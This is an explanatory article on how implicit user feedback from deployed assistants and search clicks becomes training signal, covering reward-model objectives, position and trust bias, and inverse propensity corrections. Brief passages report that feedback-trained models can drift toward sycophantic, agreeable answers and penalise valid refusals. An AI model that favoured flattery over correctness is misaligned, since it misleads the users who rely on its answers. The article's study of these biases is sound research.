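# Biases in user feedback from deployed AI systems when it is used to train reward models

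## What is implicit feedback, and how does it become a reward?

Implicit feedback is evidence about the quality of a response that someone infers from ordinary use. If a person asks an AI assistant for a cover letter and then copies the answer, the copying suggests that the answer was useful, even though the person didn't rate it. Companies that run assistants log many such events, such as when a user copies text, accepts a suggested line of code, asks for a new answer, complains, or leaves. They also log volunteered ratings, which are the thumbs and emoji reactions that users can leave on a response.

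Some of these records become training data, usually for a reward model, which learns to predict how good people will find a response. Its scores then guide the assistant's training. Traditionally, paid annotators produced the labels for reward models by comparing responses according to written guidelines. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The most obvious reason for developers to look beyond annotators is cost. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, note that contractors have to rank tens of thousands of responses for each system. Their company, Chai Research, instead took 50 million partial conversations from the logs of its chatbot app. Logs also contain real tasks, which matters to Cursor, the maker of a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues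 (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a training environment can imitate a programmer's computer quite well but imitates the programmer badly.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a report from Meta, argue that annotators' judgements may not match the priorities of everyday users. *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* offers some support. In that study, Microsoft researchers tried to predict the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users had left in Copilot conversations. An open-source RLHF-type reward model reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 17.8, against 74.1 for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since that reward model wasn't built to classify whole conversations as satisfied or dissatisfied. The reward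 models in *WildReward* (2026) learned from records of ordinary conversations, without annotated pairs. They matched or beat conventional reward models on standard tests, including some roughly ten times their size. So the logs do contain information about quality, but they also contain other information that makes them difficult to use.

### From log to reward

Suppose a user of Meta's assistant asks for help with an apology to a friend. The policy, meaning the model that produces the responses users see, writes a reply. The user can press and hold on the message and choose a heart, but according to Han and colleagues, only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The system turns the exchange into a training example containing the recent conversation (up to ten turns), the latest prompt, the response and a label, which is 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart. The response is labeled 0 whether the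 user found it useless or gratefully sent the apology without choosing a heart.

Meta's team assembled a million such examples and over-represented those with hearts, which made up 10% of the set. At the natural rate, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The team then replaced the output layer of a small language model with one that gives a single number, and trained the model to estimate the probability of a heart. The over-representation makes these estimates too high, but they can still be used to rank responses.

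This way of fitting a reward model is pointwise classification. Each response stands alone, and the training procedure penalises the model according to how surprising the label was. If *p* is the predicted probability and *s* is the label, the penalty (the "loss") is

loss = −[*s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For example, if the model predicts a 0.2 probability that the user will leave a heart and the user leaves one, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the user doesn't leave one, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

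The other common objective is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It needs two responses to the same prompt and a verdict on which is better. The reward model gives them scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and the predicted chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if A wins and 1.31 if B wins.

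When a reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, only the difference between their scores matters, so anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels. In pointwise classification, it doesn't cancel. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio of positive to negative reactions to Meta's social chat characters differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the response.

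Developers nevertheless have a reason to use the pointwise method, because a product normally shows one response per prompt and so its logs contain no pairs. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Han and colleagues took a public set of annotated pairs, discarded one response from each pair at random, and labelled the other 1 or 0 according to whether the annotator had preferred it. A pointwise model trained on this data picked the preferred response only about 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This result may not carry over to product logs, because every 0 in the test was an annotator's deliberate rejection, whereas most zeros in a product log mean only that the user didn't press anything.

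In the last step, the reward model's scores are used to train the policy. In the general method, as Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights. Meta's version samples four responses to each prompt and trains on the best one. It also penalises the policy for moving too far from the starting model and uses separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The trained model received more hearts but also developed some odd habits. Chai's method doesn't change the chatbot's weights. It generates several replies and shows the user the one with the highest score.

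Some products have no separate reward model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns directly from which suggestions programmers accept. In its simplified account, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing nothing whenever *p* is below 25%. These rewards depend on how rejection is defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the delay is only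 because the programmer stopped to answer the phone.

### The signals and their usual readings

Every signal must be interpreted before it can become a label. The table lists the common interpretations, with an example of how each can mislead.

| Signal | How developers read it | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The response was helpful or accurate | Politeness at the end of a chat |
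| Thumbs-down | Something went wrong | Annoyance at a proper refusal |
| Heart | The response was excellent or moving | A warm goodbye |
| Copying | The text was useful enough to keep | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Accepting code | The suggestion was what the programmer wanted | It was quicker to accept and repair |
| Retrying | The response was unsatisfactory | Curiosity about another version |
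| Continuing | The response was engaging | The problem remains unsolved |
| Returning the next day | The product is useful | Habit, or an employer's instructions |
| Follow-up message | Praise, complaint or a request for a fix reveals what the user thought | The user has a new idea |

The exact rules for these signals matter more than their names. Nie and colleagues count a conversation as continuing if the user replies within ten minutes. Irvine and colleagues, in the simplest version of their rule, label a response 1 if the user replies at all and 0 otherwise, so the last response of every conversation gets a 0 even if it answered the user's question. For retries, they label a response 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 otherwise. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried a minimum length for the user's next message, reasoning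 that people write more when they are interested. They concede that a long reply may be an angry complaint about the bot.

Two signals can also conflict. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats users returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness, and adds that less time in the product often means it worked. A company that trained on continued conversation would instead be rewarding more time in the product.

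GitHub originally tuned its Copilot code completions for the highest possible acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short and simple suggestions, according to its *The road to better completions*. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. Follow-up messages offer more detail than a click. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to label the y-axis of a plot, which implies that the first plot was unsatisfactory. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements made reward models considerably better at predicting which of two responses a person preferred.

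Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with later use. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day responses that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. They controlled for first-day usage, but users who give hearts may have been more enthusiastic to begin with.

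Volunteered ratings such as thumbs and hearts are explicit feedback in form, since the user is expressing an opinion on purpose, but they share most of the defects of behavioural traces such as clicks because users choose whether to give them. An annotator has to judge every item in a batch, while a user's decision to rate depends on mood, on the topic and on how the conversation has gone. Asking users directly does not quite remove the problem. Chai's app selects 5% of responses and requests a star rating on them, but users still choose whether to answer.

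### What must happen before a signal appears

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write a recorded copy as a product of two hidden quantities, preference and action: the user must like the response and must also do something about it. Two earlier conditions belong in front of these. The product has to show the response, and the user has to look at it, an event that researchers call examination. In full,

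P(signal) = P(shown) × P(examined, if shown) × P(judged favourably, if examined) × P(acted on, if judged favourably)

This is an idealisation, since people sometimes copy text they dislike, but it shows where each distortion enters. Suppose 90% of users read a piece of tax advice, 80% of those readers approve, and 1% of the approving readers leave a heart. The heart rate is 0.72%. Cheerful small talk has the same readership and only 60% approval, but 2% of those who approve leave a heart, so its rate is 1.08%, and a reward model trained on hearts will score the small talk higher.

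**Position bias** occurs when an item's place on the screen affects whether users examine or choose it. It matters most when a product shows several items at once, such as a list of suggestions or two answers side by side. If a user never scrolls to the fourth suggestion, their failure to choose it is not evidence of what they think of it.

**Presentation effects** come from a response's length, formatting, tone, wording or speed rather than its content. They can affect whether users examine a response, as when users leave a long block of text unread, and how they judge it, as when a tidy layout makes a weak argument look competent.

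**Selection bias** arises because the cases with feedback differ systematically from those without. It affects the tax advice at the final step, where readers who approve seldom act. Selection also happens at the beginning, because the log contains reactions only to responses from the logging policy, the policy that was running when users left the feedback.

The remaining problem is that a favourable judgement shows satisfaction, which is the user's approval at the time of reacting, and not necessarily correctness, which is whether the response is true, works, or properly does or declines the task, whatever the user thinks of it. A person who receives a friendly answer with the wrong medicine dose may be entirely satisfied. Conversely, Han and colleagues' reward model gave valid refusals lower scores because users rarely react warmly to being refused. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed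 with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but warns that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The gap between satisfaction and correctness would remain even if every user examined and rated every response.

### Noise and bias

Developers often call user feedback "noisy" when they mean either of two different problems. Noise in the strict sense is error that affects good and bad responses alike. If 20% of users press the wrong thumbs button by accident, a response that 70% of people like will show 62% approval, and one that 50% like will still show 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the order stays the same, and a reward model can learn it with enough records.

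In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, disagreement among annotators did little harm to a reward model's training, at least for a quality as subjective as how engaging a chat response is. Three annotators judged each pair of responses. One reward model learned only from pairs on which all three agreed, and another learned from one randomly chosen annotator's judgment on every pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, they scored 70.9% and 71.0%, against 66.8% for a model with no training on this data.

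The rarity of hearts also mostly adds noise. If one satisfied user in a thousand leaves a heart, whatever the kind of response, a developer only needs more data. At Meta's rate of 0.1%, a million responses yield about a thousand hearts, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 6% of its true value. A hundred million responses would narrow that to 0.6%.

Bias is systematic error related to the response, so collecting more data does not remove it. In Meta's training data, messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users tend to leave hearts as they sign off. With a hundred times more data, the reward model would learn this association more precisely.

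## What did search engines learn about why people click?

Search companies had to deal with biased feedback long before anyone trained a reward model on chat logs. A results page usually lists about ten links, and users choose between short summaries (a title, an extract and a web address) before reading any of the pages. Their clicks therefore depend on which summaries they look at and what they expect the pages to contain. The simplest way to train a ranking system on click logs was to treat each click as a vote for the page, which ignored both of these influences.

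Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded people's eye movements to see how they choose which search results to click. They asked 34 students at Cornell University to use Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and got usable eye recordings from 29 of the students. The recordings showed a simple form of position bias. Students looked at the first and second results about equally often and at the next few less, and their attention dropped again after the sixth, roughly where the visible part of the page ended.

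Position bias doesn't fully explain the clicks. The students clicked on the first result much more often than the second, even though they looked at both about equally. Google may have put the better result first, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 22 students and secretly reordered the results for some of them. One group saw Google's normal results, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole list in reverse order. When asked afterwards, no student had suspected anything. Separate judges compared the summaries, so the researchers knew when the second result was the better one. The table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

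| Order of results | Better result | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

With the top two results swapped, the students chose the better one on 15 of 16 pages (94%) when it was first, but on only 7 of 17 (41%) when it was second. If only quality mattered, these rates would have been equal. Joachims and colleagues concluded that people trust Google to put the best result at the top, and they called this effect trust bias. In *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) distinguish trust bias, which adds clicks on poor results that people have examined, from position bias, which prevents clicks on good results that nobody examines.

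The evidence for trust is weaker than the evidence for position. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer article on the same experiments, presents trust only as a conjecture. People may instead take the first result that looks good enough. The eye recordings offer some support for this, since students who clicked on the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. The tracker missed some glances (it caught a look at the clicked first result itself in only 91% of cases), but students probably made many of these clicks without comparing results. The counts in the table are also small, and each student contributed several observations.

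When the results were shown in reverse order, students clicked further down the list, at an average rank of 4.03 instead of 2.66, so they did respond to quality. But the results they clicked were also worse, averaging 2.45 on the judges' ranking, where 1 is best, against 2.10 with the normal list. A mediocre page can therefore collect clicks because the results around it are worse.

A much larger test also found that position and quality both matter. In April 2016, Wikimedia Research swapped the second and third results in about half of 295,129 search sessions. With or without the swap, second place got more clicks than third, but third place was clicked more often than usual when it held the result the search engine had ranked second.

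### Clicked over skipped

Joachims and colleagues worked around these biases by treating clicks as comparisons. If a user skips the second result and clicks on the third, a developer records only that this user preferred the third to the second, not that the third is good or the second bad. The user had probably seen both, since students who clicked on the third result had already looked at the second 83% of the time. The user also chose the third result despite its lower position and any trust they had in Google. And because the comparison is between two results on the same page, the overall quality of the page matters less.

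In the first experiment, these preferences agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. The judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time, so even a very good method couldn't have scored much higher. Changing the order of the results made no significant difference. Agreement was 79.6% when the researchers swapped the top two results and 83.0% when they reversed the list. Clicks are a much less stable measure of how good a result is on its own, because moving the result changes how many clicks it gets.

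Some other comparisons were less reliable. One rule preferred a clicked result to the unclicked one immediately below it. In the first experiment its accuracy was 84.1%, slightly higher than the skipping rule's, but it was only 66.7% when the top two results were swapped and 70.0% when the list was reversed. Much of its accuracy in the first experiment came from agreeing with Google's ranking, which was already good. The researchers calculated that a user who always clicked the first result blindly would have produced preferences that were 62.4% accurate under this rule.

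*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out a different flaw in the skipping rule. The rule always favours the lower of two results, so the data never contain evidence that the existing order is right. A ranking system could satisfy every pair by reversing each list, and systems trained on such pairs tend to do this unless developers add safeguards. This is a form of selection bias. The comparisons are misleading as a whole, even if each one is fairly accurate.

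### Two models of a click

To learn from clicks that agree with the existing order, a developer has to estimate how likely the user was to look at each result. Click models do this by describing how a user moves through the page. The position-based model is the simplest:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(relevant)

"Relevant" here means that a user who examines the result will click on it. The chance that a user examines a result depends only on its rank, not on the other results on the page.

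In the cascade model, the user starts at the top and considers each result in turn, clicks on the first one that seems relevant, and stops. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the relevance probabilities of the first three results, then

P(click on the third) = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × *r*₃

Suppose a page has three results, A, B and C, with relevance probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. For the position-based model, suppose also that users examine the three positions 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. In the cascade model, the chance that a user reaches each result follows from the relevance of the results above it.

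| Result | Relevance | Examined (position-based) | Clicked (position-based) | Examined (cascade) | Clicked (cascade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| B | 0.3 | 80% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
| C | 0.6 | 50% | 30% | 28% | 17% |

In both models, C gets far fewer clicks than A, although they are equally relevant. A developer who knows the examination rate can correct for this by dividing the click rate by it. Under the position-based model, dividing C's click rate of 30% by its examination rate of 50% gives its relevance of 0.6. Inverse propensity scoring is based on this idea.

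The models predict different outcomes if the search engine replaces A with a poor result whose relevance is 0.1. In the position-based model, 30% of users still click C. In the cascade model, the share who click C rises from 17% to about 38% (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6), even though C and its position haven't changed, because fewer users stop at the top result.

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) tested four explanations of position bias by altering the rankings of a major search engine. The cascade model best explained clicks at the first few ranks, and simple models in which attention declines with rank fitted poorly. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives an example of why the simple models fail. When British users searched for "myspace", 97% clicked on the main MySpace site if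 it came first, but only 11% did if it came second, below the British MySpace site, because most people looked no further than the first result. A model based only on position predicted from the second-place figures that 21% would click on the main site in first place, since moving up from second to first roughly doubles clicks on average.

The cascade model can't account for a user who clicks on two results, and the position-based model has held up well in other products. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search* (Wang, Golbandi and colleagues, 2018) estimated how often Google users examined each rank when searching their own email and files. One set of estimates came from shuffling all the top results and the other from swapping neighbouring pairs. The two sets matched closely, as they should if examination depends mainly on rank. The better model may therefore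 depend on the product, and a correction that suits one results page could be wrong for another.

A developer also can't use the average click rate at each rank to measure how often people examine results there. Search engines put better results at the top, so the averages reflect both the rank and the quality of the results that usually appear there. If a result only ever appears third, a low click rate might mean that the result is poor or that few people look there. Chapelle and Zhang note that separating the two effects requires a log in which the same result appears at different ranks.

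### Attraction and satisfaction

Both models measure whether a summary attracts a click, which is not quite the same as whether the page is good. Yue, Patel and Roehrig studied the difference at Google in 2010. Search engines print query words in bold, so a summary with many matching words stands out. According to *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), a blog post about their paper, they looked at how bold words in the title and extract changed click rates, and found that people favoured results with more attractive titles, a presentation effect. The paper also notes that people click on the last result more than expected because they often jump to the bottom of the page, whereas the cascade model assumes they scan steadily downward.

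Familiar names can also influence clicks. Chapelle and Zhang found that people searching for travel insurance tended to click on well-known insurance companies, even though smaller specialist firms were more relevant by paid editors' standards. Overall, the preferences they inferred from clicks contradicted the editors' in 20% of pairs. Sometimes the editors misjudged what users wanted. For the query "adobe", they preferred the company's home page, while most users wanted the link to its Acrobat Reader software.

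Chapelle and Zhang's click model calculates a page's relevance by multiplying the probability that a user who sees its summary will click by the probability that a user who clicks will be satisfied. For example, if a page has a flashy summary that attracts 80% of those who see it, but the page satisfies only a quarter of those who click, its relevance is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. A page with a dull summary that attracts 40% and satisfies 90% of them scores 0.36, even though it gets half as many clicks. In this model, users keep looking until they are satisfied or give up, so a further click is evidence that the previous page did not satisfy them.

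The idea is sensible, but satisfaction was difficult to estimate from clicks on results alone. Including satisfaction made the model's rankings only 0.5% better than using attraction alone, which was not statistically significant. The gain rose to 1.2%, and became significant, when the researchers also accounted for clicks elsewhere on the page, such as on the "next" button. Someone who opens a result and then asks for the next page probably wasn't satisfied, but the original model had treated that last result as a success.

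Another possible clue is dwell time, or how long a user stays on a page after clicking on it. If someone returns to the results after three seconds, the page was probably no help. The early research, which Joachims and colleagues reviewed in 2007, was mixed. Morita and Shinoda found in 1994 that people spent longer on news stories that interested them. In 2004, Kelly and Belkin found that reading time didn't indicate relevance in search, because it varied so much between people and tasks. Fox and colleagues had more success in 2005 by combining reading time with other signals, including how the user left the results page.

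The Wikimedia test shows how dwell time can mislead. When the second and third results were in the wrong order, a smaller share of sessions included a click, but the users who did click stayed longer on the pages they opened. The researchers suspected a selection effect, since people who click on a less relevant list may be more motivated or experienced than those who click on a good one. If so, the longer visits don't show that the worse ranking led people to better pages. The researchers also warned that a flaw in how they formed the control group might have distorted some of the figures.

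Dwell time is no use when a user never clicks. Users sometimes don't click because the results page has already answered their question, which search researchers call good abandonment. One question in the Cornell experiments asked where the tallest mountain in New York is, and a summary that named the place could have answered it without a click. Click models can penalise a result for having such a summary. In the three-result example, about 11% of users leave without clicking under the cascade model, which treats each of them as having rejected all three results. If B's summary contained the answer, users who read it and left without clicking would lower B's estimated relevance.

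Good abandonment, when users leave without clicking because the results page already answered their question, matters more as results pages answer more questions themselves. *Google the Gatekeeper*, by Gleason, Hu and colleagues, describes how Google now supplements its links with components such as featured snippets, which show information extracted from web pages. An AI assistant's response is usually the whole answer, so there may be nothing to click.

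A missing click can also have more mundane causes. Chapelle and Zhang found that many users who ignored the search results had clicked on something else, such as an advertisement or a spelling suggestion. To tell these cases apart, a search company has to look at the rest of the session. For instance, a user who immediately rephrases the query probably didn't find the answer. Fox and colleagues found that the number of results pages a search produced helped indicate whether the person was satisfied with the session.

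## How do counterfactual corrections remove position bias?

If a developer knows that users look at the third search result only half the time, they can correct for this by counting each click on it twice. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) applies this idea by weighting each click by one over the result's propensity, which is the probability that its feedback could be observed. For position bias, this is the probability that the user examines the result. Researchers use IPS for counterfactual learning to rank, which means training a ranking system from old click logs as if position had not influenced the clicks.

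In their 2016 paper on unbiased ranking, Joachims and colleagues derived the method from the position-based click model. Let *c* be 1 if the user clicks on a result and 0 otherwise, let *p* be the probability that users examine the result's rank, and let *r* be the result's relevance, meaning the probability that a user who examines it will click. The average values of a click and of a weighted click are then

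E[*c*] = *p* × *r*

E[*c* / *p*] = (*p* × *r*) / *p* = *r*

The average weighted click equals the relevance, whatever the rank. Suppose result A has a relevance of 0.4 and always appears first, where every user examines it. Result B has a relevance of 0.6 but always appears second, where only half of users examine it. After 1,000 page views, the expected log looks like this:

| Result | Relevance | Propensity | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
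|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 300 | 2 | 600 |

A has more raw clicks, but B correctly ranks higher once the clicks are weighted. The developer doesn't need to know which users looked at B, because a missing click adds zero whether the user rejected the result or never saw it, and the extra weight on the clicks makes up for the users who never saw it.

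The method weights each click separately, so it works even if no query repeats. Click models that estimate each page's relevance to each query usually require many instances of the same query. That is unrealistic in email search, for example, where each person searches a private collection.

Vardasbi and colleagues list three assumptions that the derivation depends on: the click model is right, the developer knows the propensities, and no propensity is zero. The developer needs to know only the ratios between propensities, since doubling all of them halves every weight and leaves the order of the results unchanged. Joachims and colleagues proved that, given enough data, IPS still finds the best ranking if users sometimes click on irrelevant results or ignore relevant ones, as long as these mistakes are equally common at every rank.

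### Training on weighted clicks

Joachims and colleagues train a ranker to minimize the sum of the relevant results' ranks. Each click adds the rank that the new ranker would give the clicked result, multiplied by the click's weight. With raw clicks, putting A first scores (400 × 1) + (300 × 2) = 1,000 and putting B first scores 1,100, so training would choose the wrong order. With weighted clicks, the totals are 1,600 and 1,400, so B comes first. *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues, 2019) extended the proof to neural networks and to other measures of ranking quality, including those that give extra credit for relevant results near the top.

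Joachims and colleagues first tested the method on simulated clicks. They used a Yahoo dataset in which human judges had rated the pages for each query, and simulated users whose chance of examining a result was one over its rank, or 10% at rank ten. About a third of the simulated clicks landed on irrelevant results. A ranker trained on the raw clicks hardly improved as the data grew, while one trained with IPS approached the quality of a ranker trained on the judges' ratings. However, the simulated users followed the same click model as the correction, and the correction used their true propensities, so the result shows only how well IPS can work when its assumptions hold.

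The researchers also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. They trained on 21 days of real clicks, then showed users lists that mixed the results of two rankers and recorded which ranker's results got more clicks. The IPS ranker beat the existing hand-tuned one on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. Against a ranker trained on raw clicks, it won on 95 queries and lost on 60, with 102 ties.

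IPS suits pairwise training better than pointwise training. Pairwise training compares a clicked result with the others on the page, and only the clicked result needs a weight. In pointwise training, an unclicked result also becomes an example, with a label of 0 even if nobody looked at it. To weight that example properly, the developer would have to know whether the user examined it. Wang and colleagues tried two workarounds on real clicks from Google's email search, and neither beat a pointwise model with no correction. A pairwise model with a correction scored 1.3% higher than that uncorrected model. Meta's reward model for hearts is pointwise, so it would face the same difficulty.

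### Finding the propensities

To estimate propensities, a developer has to separate the effect of examination from that of relevance. The most direct way is to shuffle the results for a small share of users. Every position then holds results of the same average relevance, so any difference in click rates comes from examination. If users click the first position in 30% of page views and the third in 15%, they examine the third half as often.

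Shuffling results makes the product worse while it lasts. Wang and colleagues measured the damage in two Google services by averaging the reciprocal of the rank of the result each user clicked. This average falls when users have to look further down the list to find what they want.

| Change to the results | Email search | File search |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the top three (email) or top five (files) | −13.9% | −31.0% |
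| Swapping first and second | −6.8% | −12.4% |
| Swapping second and third | −0.6% (not significant) | +3.8% (not significant) |

Swapping pairs of results disrupts rankings less than shuffling them all. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with one at a random rank down to 21. If top results get clicks 40% of the time when left in first place and 10% when moved to fifth, users examine fifth place a quarter as often as first. This ratio is the propensity, and the smallest they found was about 0.12. Wang and colleagues swapped neighbouring results and multiplied the ratios. If users examine the second result 80% as often as the first, and the third 75% as often as the second, they examine the third 60% as often as the first.

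A developer can sometimes use existing logs instead of deliberately swapping results. Search companies often run two rankers at once in an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. If one ranker puts a page second and the other puts it fourth, the position a user sees it in is random, just as in a deliberate swap. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, call this intervention harvesting. Logs from successive versions of a ranker can also work if the users and their queries haven't changed much in between.

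They tested this method on the full-text search engine of arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. About half of 53,000 real queries went to a swap experiment, and the rest went to one of three rankers with no further changes. The estimates from the three rankers mostly fell within the swap experiment's margin of error. Their own margin was smaller because they used every pair of ranks at which a paper had appeared. The method's estimates were also close to those of a swap experiment in Google Drive, even though the two rankers there gave identical top-five lists for 75% of queries. The method can't work if the rankers always agree, and in simulations its errors grew as the rankers became very similar. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends it to cases where examination depends on the context of the search as well as on position.

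Other methods estimate relevance and examination together from an ordinary log. Wang and colleagues use expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between filling in missing information and updating its estimates. Suppose the current estimates are that users examine result B half the time and that B's relevance is 0.6. B received 300 clicks in 1,000 page views. EM attributes 500 of the 700 views without a click to users who never looked at B, and the other 200 to users who looked and rejected it. It also counts 60% of the 500 who never looked, or 300, as users who would have liked B. Adding them to the 300 who clicked gives 600 out of 1,000, which matches the relevance estimate of 0.6. If the result differed, EM would update the estimate and repeat the calculation.

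The same log would fit just as well if everyone examined B and only 30% liked it, so the procedure needs data on B at more than one rank. But in email search, a message might appear in only one search by one person. Wang and colleagues therefore predict relevance from a result's features, such as how well it matches the query, so the procedure can learn from similar messages at different ranks. They call this regression-based EM.

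In their test on real clicks, they trained on one week of data and tested on the next, with about four million queries in each. For email, correcting with the EM propensities improved the ranking by 1.95% over no correction, nearly as much as the 2.14% from swap-based propensities. For files, correction helped little. The swap-based propensities improved the ranking by 0.15%, and the EM propensities made no significant difference. The test clicks were also biased, so the researchers weighted them with the swap-based propensities, and the scores therefore depend on those estimates being right. In Agarwal and colleagues' Google Drive experiment, regression-based EM gave propensities that differed considerably from the swap-based ones.

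*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) uses a click model in which a click requires both examination and relevance. The probability of a click is the product of the probabilities of examination and relevance, so dividing it by either one gives the other. The paper's dual learning algorithm trains a ranker and a propensity model together, using each to compute the weights for training the other.

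On simulated clicks, dual learning did as well as a correction based on shuffling. On a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, the same type of neural network scored 0.704 with raw clicks, 0.725 with propensities from shuffling, 0.729 with dual learning and 0.740 with human ratings. The researchers then changed how strongly position affected the simulated users, as a redesign might. When position mattered less than it had during the shuffling experiment, the outdated propensities gave worse rankings than no correction, while dual learning adapted.

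Ai and colleagues also trained on 3.3 million real sessions from a commercial search engine and tested the results against human ratings for 100 separate queries. Dual learning scored 0.582 on another quality measure, compared with 0.521 for the better of two click models and 0.500 for raw clicks. Agarwal, Takatsu and colleagues raise the main objection to such methods, which is that they need an accurate model of relevance to begin with, when the original problem was how to get one. Ai and colleagues suspect that dual learning fails when even the best available ranker is poor.

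A more recent proposal gets the relevance estimates from a language model. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, work for Viator, a website that sells tours and displays them in a grid. They asked GPT-4o-mini to score how well each tour matched a search, from 0 to 100, and then compared tours with the same score in different positions:

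P(examined at position *k*) = P(click | score, position *k*) / P(click | score, position 1)

If users click on tours with a score of 80 in 10% of cases when they come first and 4% when they come sixth, the propensity of sixth place for that score is 0.4. The final estimate averages this ratio over all the scores. The formula assumes that users always examine the first tour and that, among tours with the same score, position is unrelated to relevance. The second assumption is doubtful. If Viator's ranker uses past bookings, for instance, and the language model doesn't, the tours in higher positions are better than others with the same score. The method would then count some of the effect of their quality as position bias.

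As a check, the researchers estimated the propensities separately for excellent, good and fair scores, using 8,439 real searches. The three curves nearly coincided, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because information missing from the scores could distort all three in the same way. The estimates also showed patterns that a simple list model would miss. For example, in the second row of the grid, users examined the fourth tour about 10% more often than the third, perhaps because it sits at the edge of the screen. On past data, a ranker trained with these propensities matched the existing one on a standard measure and did about 2% better on a version that gives more weight to bookings from lower positions. The researchers had not yet tested it on live users.

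### Why trust bias needs a different correction

Trust bias adds clicks on poor results, and Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no set of IPS weights can correct for this in general.

In their model, users who examine a result click on it with one probability if it is relevant and a lower one if it is not, and both can change with rank. Call these probabilities *e*⁺ and *e*⁻. If *r* is the probability that the result is relevant, then

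P(click) = *p* × [*e*⁺*r* + *e*⁻(1 − *r*)] = *αr* + *β*

where *α* = *p*(*e*⁺ − *e*⁻) and *β* = *pe*⁻. This is the equation of a straight line. The slope *α* measures how much relevance affects clicks at that rank, and the offset *β* is the click rate of a completely irrelevant result.

Results A and B again have relevance 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose users always click on relevant results they examine, and also click on 60% of the irrelevant results they examine in first place and 20% in second. As before, everyone examines first place and half examine second. First place then has a slope of 0.4 and an offset of 0.6, and second place has a slope of 0.4 and an offset of 0.1. In 1,000 page views, A gets 760 clicks in first place and B gets 340 in second. IPS doubles B's clicks to 680, so A still comes out ahead even though it is less relevant.

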